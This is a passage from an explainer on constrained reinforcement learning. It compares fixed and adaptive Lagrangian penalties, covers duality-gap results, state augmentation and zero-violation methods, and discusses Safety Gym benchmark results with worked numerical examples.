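The two-route robot needs a penalty of exactly 30 and some luck. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is not limited to this kind of example. In its simplest task, an agent moves between three places, which we can picture as a hallway and two rooms. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to the hallway. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway.

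In an environment with a hallway and two rooms, an agent that flips a fair coin at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result. Suppose a designer tries to get this behaviour from rewards alone, giving 1 per step in the hallway, λ₁ in the first room and λ₂ in the second. If both room rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hallway, which leaves too little for the rooms. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it stays in the first room forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin flip.

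This seems to conflict with an earlier theorem from some of the same researchers. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP can, in one sense, be solved through its penalties. For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves. A policy within the budget has a Lagrangian value at least as high as its reward, so g(λ) is never below the best reward possible within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises g(λ). The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best reward within the budget.

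For the two routes,

g(λ) = max{ 10 − 0.1λ, 4 + 0.1λ }.

This falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 8 at λ = 20 and 7 at λ = 30, then rises. The minimum, 7, equals the best mixture's return, so the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition).

The proof relies on the fact that any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of some third policy. A budget halfway between two others therefore allows a reward at least halfway between their best rewards. The two-route robot can earn 4 with a budget of 0 and 10 with a budget of 0.2, so it can earn at least 7 with a budget of 0.1. This means the graph of the best reward against the budget never bends upwards, which is the condition for a zero gap. The argument fails without randomisation.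 A robot that had to choose one route for good could earn only 4 with a budget of 0.1, and the gap would be 3.

The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the best value, while the designer needs a policy. At λ = 30, the Lagrangian is 7 for the equal mixture, for always going fast and for always going slow. In the three-place task, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 gives every policy a Lagrangian of 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is the largest share of time the agent can spend in the hallway. The right penalties therefore give the best achievable value, but they don't single out the best policy from the others that maximise the Lagrangian. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while a CMDP often requires one that does.

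### Keeping the multiplier running

One solution is to let the multiplier λ keep changing after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add λ to the agent's state and train the agent to act well for many values of λ. During deployment, λ rises when a constraint is violated and falls when it is satisfied, and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly. The multiplier therefore records how far the agent has fallen behind on each constraint.

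In a test, an agent on a square floor had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

Their theorem guarantees that the agent satisfies its constraints in the long run and that its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best, where η is the step size and B is the largest amount by which a single reading can differ from the budget. We can apply this bound to the two-route example. Each of the delivery robot's trips has either one crash or none, so B is 0.9. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.2, η has to be about 0.5. If λ starts at 0, the robot then makes about 600 fast trips before λ reaches 30, with about 120 crashes where the budget allowed 60. A larger step would shorten this period but weaken the guarantee.

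Common primal-dual algorithms change the policy gradually while they adjust λ, which adds a further delay. In the three-place task, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. The final policy also isn't necessarily a good one. For the delivery robot, it would be always fast or always slow, depending on when training stopped. Averaging all the policies from training would solve this in principle, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical.

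### When a fixed penalty is enough

Suppose the delivery robot's designer accepts no crashes at all. The best policy is then to go slow every time, and any fixed penalty above 30 produces it. Massiani and colleagues' sufficient penalties work for the same reason. Paternain and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero. But a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, so by linear programming theory some finite penalty is large enough whenever a policy without harm exists.

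A fixed penalty is also simpler. The designer can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the task stays the same throughout training, and there is no second step size to tune. An adaptive penalty can grow too large when the budget is zero, because measured harm can't be negative and so the update can never lower λ. If η is 0.1 and the robot crashes 1,000 times during training, λ ends up at least 100 even if 31 would have been enough. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that this makes results highly sensitive to the starting value of λ.

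A designer can also turn a positive budget into a budget of zero. Suppose the robot may take three steps a day in the puddle. If its state includes the number of puddle steps it has already taken that day, the designer can penalise only the fourth. A large enough penalty then keeps the robot within its limit every day, not just on average, as long as some policy can avoid the fourth step with certainty. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this approach with modified versions of DQN and SAC, two standard algorithms. The disadvantage is that tracking the count adds states. Nine cells and four possible counts make 36 states, not including those in which the robot has exceeded the limit.

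The size of the penalty still matters in this approach. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its method with an earlier one by Sootla and colleagues, which makes the reward minus infinity once the agent has used up its budget, to try to satisfy the constraint almost surely. The newer method adjusts the reward by the change in a potential that depends on the running total of harm. This keeps every adjustment bounded, which the paper's proof requires.

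### A budget in the designer's own units

A designer may well know how many crashes per trip are acceptable, but the penalty needed to achieve that rate changes with the task, as it did for the satellite. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement.

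If the delivery company doubles the payment for fast trips to 20, the penalty at which the robot switches rises from 30 to 80. With a penalty of 31, which used to prevent all crashes, the robot now goes fast every time. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy still uses each route half the time. However, the adaptive multiplier has to climb from about 30 to 80, and the robot exceeds its budget in the meantime.

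Ray and colleagues also expect constraints to transfer better between tasks. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another. They acknowledge the objection that a designer can misspecify the harm signal, just as with a reward, and suggest learning the harm signal from human data too.

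### Harm within the budget

A CMDP limits *expected* harm, so harm can still vary widely between trips. One robot might have one collision on every trip, while another has none on 99 trips and 100 on the next. Both average one collision per trip. Ray and colleagues describe constraints that can distinguish these cases, such as a limit on the average harm in the worst 1% of trips. That average is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

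Most CMDP methods also guarantee the budget only for the finished policy, and an adaptive penalty that starts at zero permits violations until it has risen. Zero-violation methods try to keep every policy within the budget from the first episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) defines safety as a limit p on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before it reaches its goal, and ends the episode when the agent enters one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) also allows the agent to leave unsafe states, so it covers puddles.

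Before each episode, the 2026 algorithm solves a linear program over occupation measures. It treats the task optimistically, giving the agent a bonus for uncertain actions. To be cautious about danger, it adds three times the uncertainty in the transition probabilities to each action's estimated chance of entering an unsafe state.

Suppose a trip has two moves, each with an estimated 3% chance of entering an unsafe state, and the limit p for the whole trip is 10%. If the uncertainty in each estimate is 2%, the program counts each move as 3% + 3 × 2% = 9%. The total is 18%, so it rejects the plan. Once more data has reduced the uncertainty to 0.5%, each move counts as 4.5%, and the total of 9% is within the limit.

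At first, the uncertainty may be so large that every plan fails this test, so the agent needs a safe baseline policy, as SOOPER does. The 2026 paper assumes that, in every state from which the agent could enter an unsafe one, it knows an action whose risk is at most p divided by the maximum episode length. If p is 10% and an episode has at most 20 steps, that limit is 0.5% per step.

"Zero violation" means that, with high probability, the agent never exceeds its permitted risk, but accidents can still happen. If the permitted risk p is 10%, an agent could enter an unsafe state in about 100 of 1,000 episodes and still satisfy the constraint.

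### What Safety Gym tested

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019 to give researchers a common test for constrained methods. It has three simulated robots: a simple one that moves on a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes in every episode.

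Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignored harm, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO, which tries to meet the constraint at every update. The table gives averages relative to PPO, taken over three runs in each of the 18 environments.

| Algorithm | Reward | Final harm above the budget | Harm during all of training |
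|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Both Lagrangian methods used adaptive penalties, and they brought harm close to the budget much more reliably than CPO. This surprised Ray and colleagues because earlier work had found the opposite. They left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used, which may explain part of the difference. The results show that adaptive penalties can enforce a budget, but no agent in the comparison had a fixed penalty, so we don't know whether a well-chosen one would have done as well.

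The reward column shows that this control can greatly reduce reward. The Doggo robot learned to walk when it could ignore harm, but with this robot PPO-Lagrangian earned none of plain PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 5% of it. An agent that hardly gets anywhere can satisfy a constraint without having learned to move safely.

The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the budget exactly in every episode would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it would destroy most physical robots.

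### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Wagner and colleagues tested 11 constrained methods on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a budget of zero. Their own method, SB-TRPO, addresses a weakness in CPO. If a room contains both a reward and a hazard, the quickest way to reduce harm may be to stop entering the room, so CPO can learn to stay out before it has learned to avoid the hazard. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible reduction in harm (75% in the main experiments), which allows the agent to learn how to collect the reward safely.

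In one of the harder tasks, the simple robot had to reach a series of goals among many hazards. After 20 million training steps, the averages over five runs for five of the methods were:

| Method | Reward | Harm per episode | Episodes without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

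SB-TRPO is a useful compromise here, but even the safest of these methods caused harm in about one episode in seven and earned a negative reward. In an easier task, where a one-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS all completed 100% of episodes without harm.

The benchmark has no ordinary fixed-penalty agent either. The nearest is P3O, whose multiplier rises steadily to a fixed ceiling. When Wagner and colleagues counted only the reward from episodes without harm, P3O came second to SB-TRPO in both box-pushing tasks and first in a swimming task, with 94 against 48, but it earned almost nothing in the goal task above. The P3O results are therefore mixed, and the methods also differ in ways other than the multiplier. Wagner and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they measured only the final policy because they assume that training happens where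 accidents are harmless.

Other recent work tries to refine or replace the multiplier. A single multiplier gives harm the same weight in every state, which can be too low near one hazard and needlessly high near another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a network to supply a multiplier for each state, and reports fewer violations during training across eight Safety Gymnasium tasks.

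*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an adaptive penalty with a hard override that checks one step ahead and replaces unsafe actions. On a simulated quadrotor, the agent with the adaptive penalty had a violation rate of 35.4% at its best checkpoint and 59.35% at the end of training. The override had no violations, by construction. It has a clear advantage where a reliable one-step check is available, but it cannot help once the agent is in an irrecoverable state.

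Fixed penalties still appear as baselines, but there is little guidance on how large they should be. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses two, 1 and 1,000 per violation. For the quadrotor, it also starts the penalty agents from a policy that can already fly, to avoid poor early exploration.

### Exploring under a budget

A constraint can also separate the aims of covering states evenly and limiting trap visits, which conflicted in cost-shaping. Suppose the nine-cell robot should spread its time as evenly as possible but spend at most 2% of it in the puddle. If we ignore the limits on how it can move, the best plan spends 2% in the puddle and 12.25% in each of the other eight cells. Coverage stays nearly as even as before, with entropy falling only from 2.20 to 2.14.

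In this case, a fixed penalty can meet the budget exactly. If the robot maximises entropy minus λ times its share of time in the puddle, that share is

e^(−λ) / (8 + e^(−λ)),

which equals 2% when λ is about 1.81. The two-route robot had no such penalty because its reward changed at a constant rate as it shifted from one route to the other, so it preferred one extreme or the other. Entropy is curved, so each extra visit to a crowded cell is worth less than the last, and a small change in the penalty causes only a small change in behaviour. The designer still has to find the 1.81, which an adaptive multiplier can do automatically.

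The 2026 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues uses a similar effect. Their purely optimistic algorithm changed its policy abruptly between episodes. Adding an entropy term made performance much steadier and reduced regret.

Yang and Spaan (2023) developed constrained entropy maximisation for agents that must explore before they are given a task. Their algorithm searches for a policy that covers the states as evenly as possible while keeping harm within a limit, and it adjusts the balance between coverage and harm during training. Once further visits to a trap would exceed the limit, the agent has no incentive to seek it out merely because it has rarely been there.

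*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies agents that, as with GOSPRL, collect data before they learn a task. It proves that an agent with a safe baseline policy can, with high probability, explore without violating its constraint, and still need no more data than the best unconstrained methods, up to constant factors. A designer who already has such a policy may therefore need little extra data to keep exploration safe, but without one the agent has no safe starting point.
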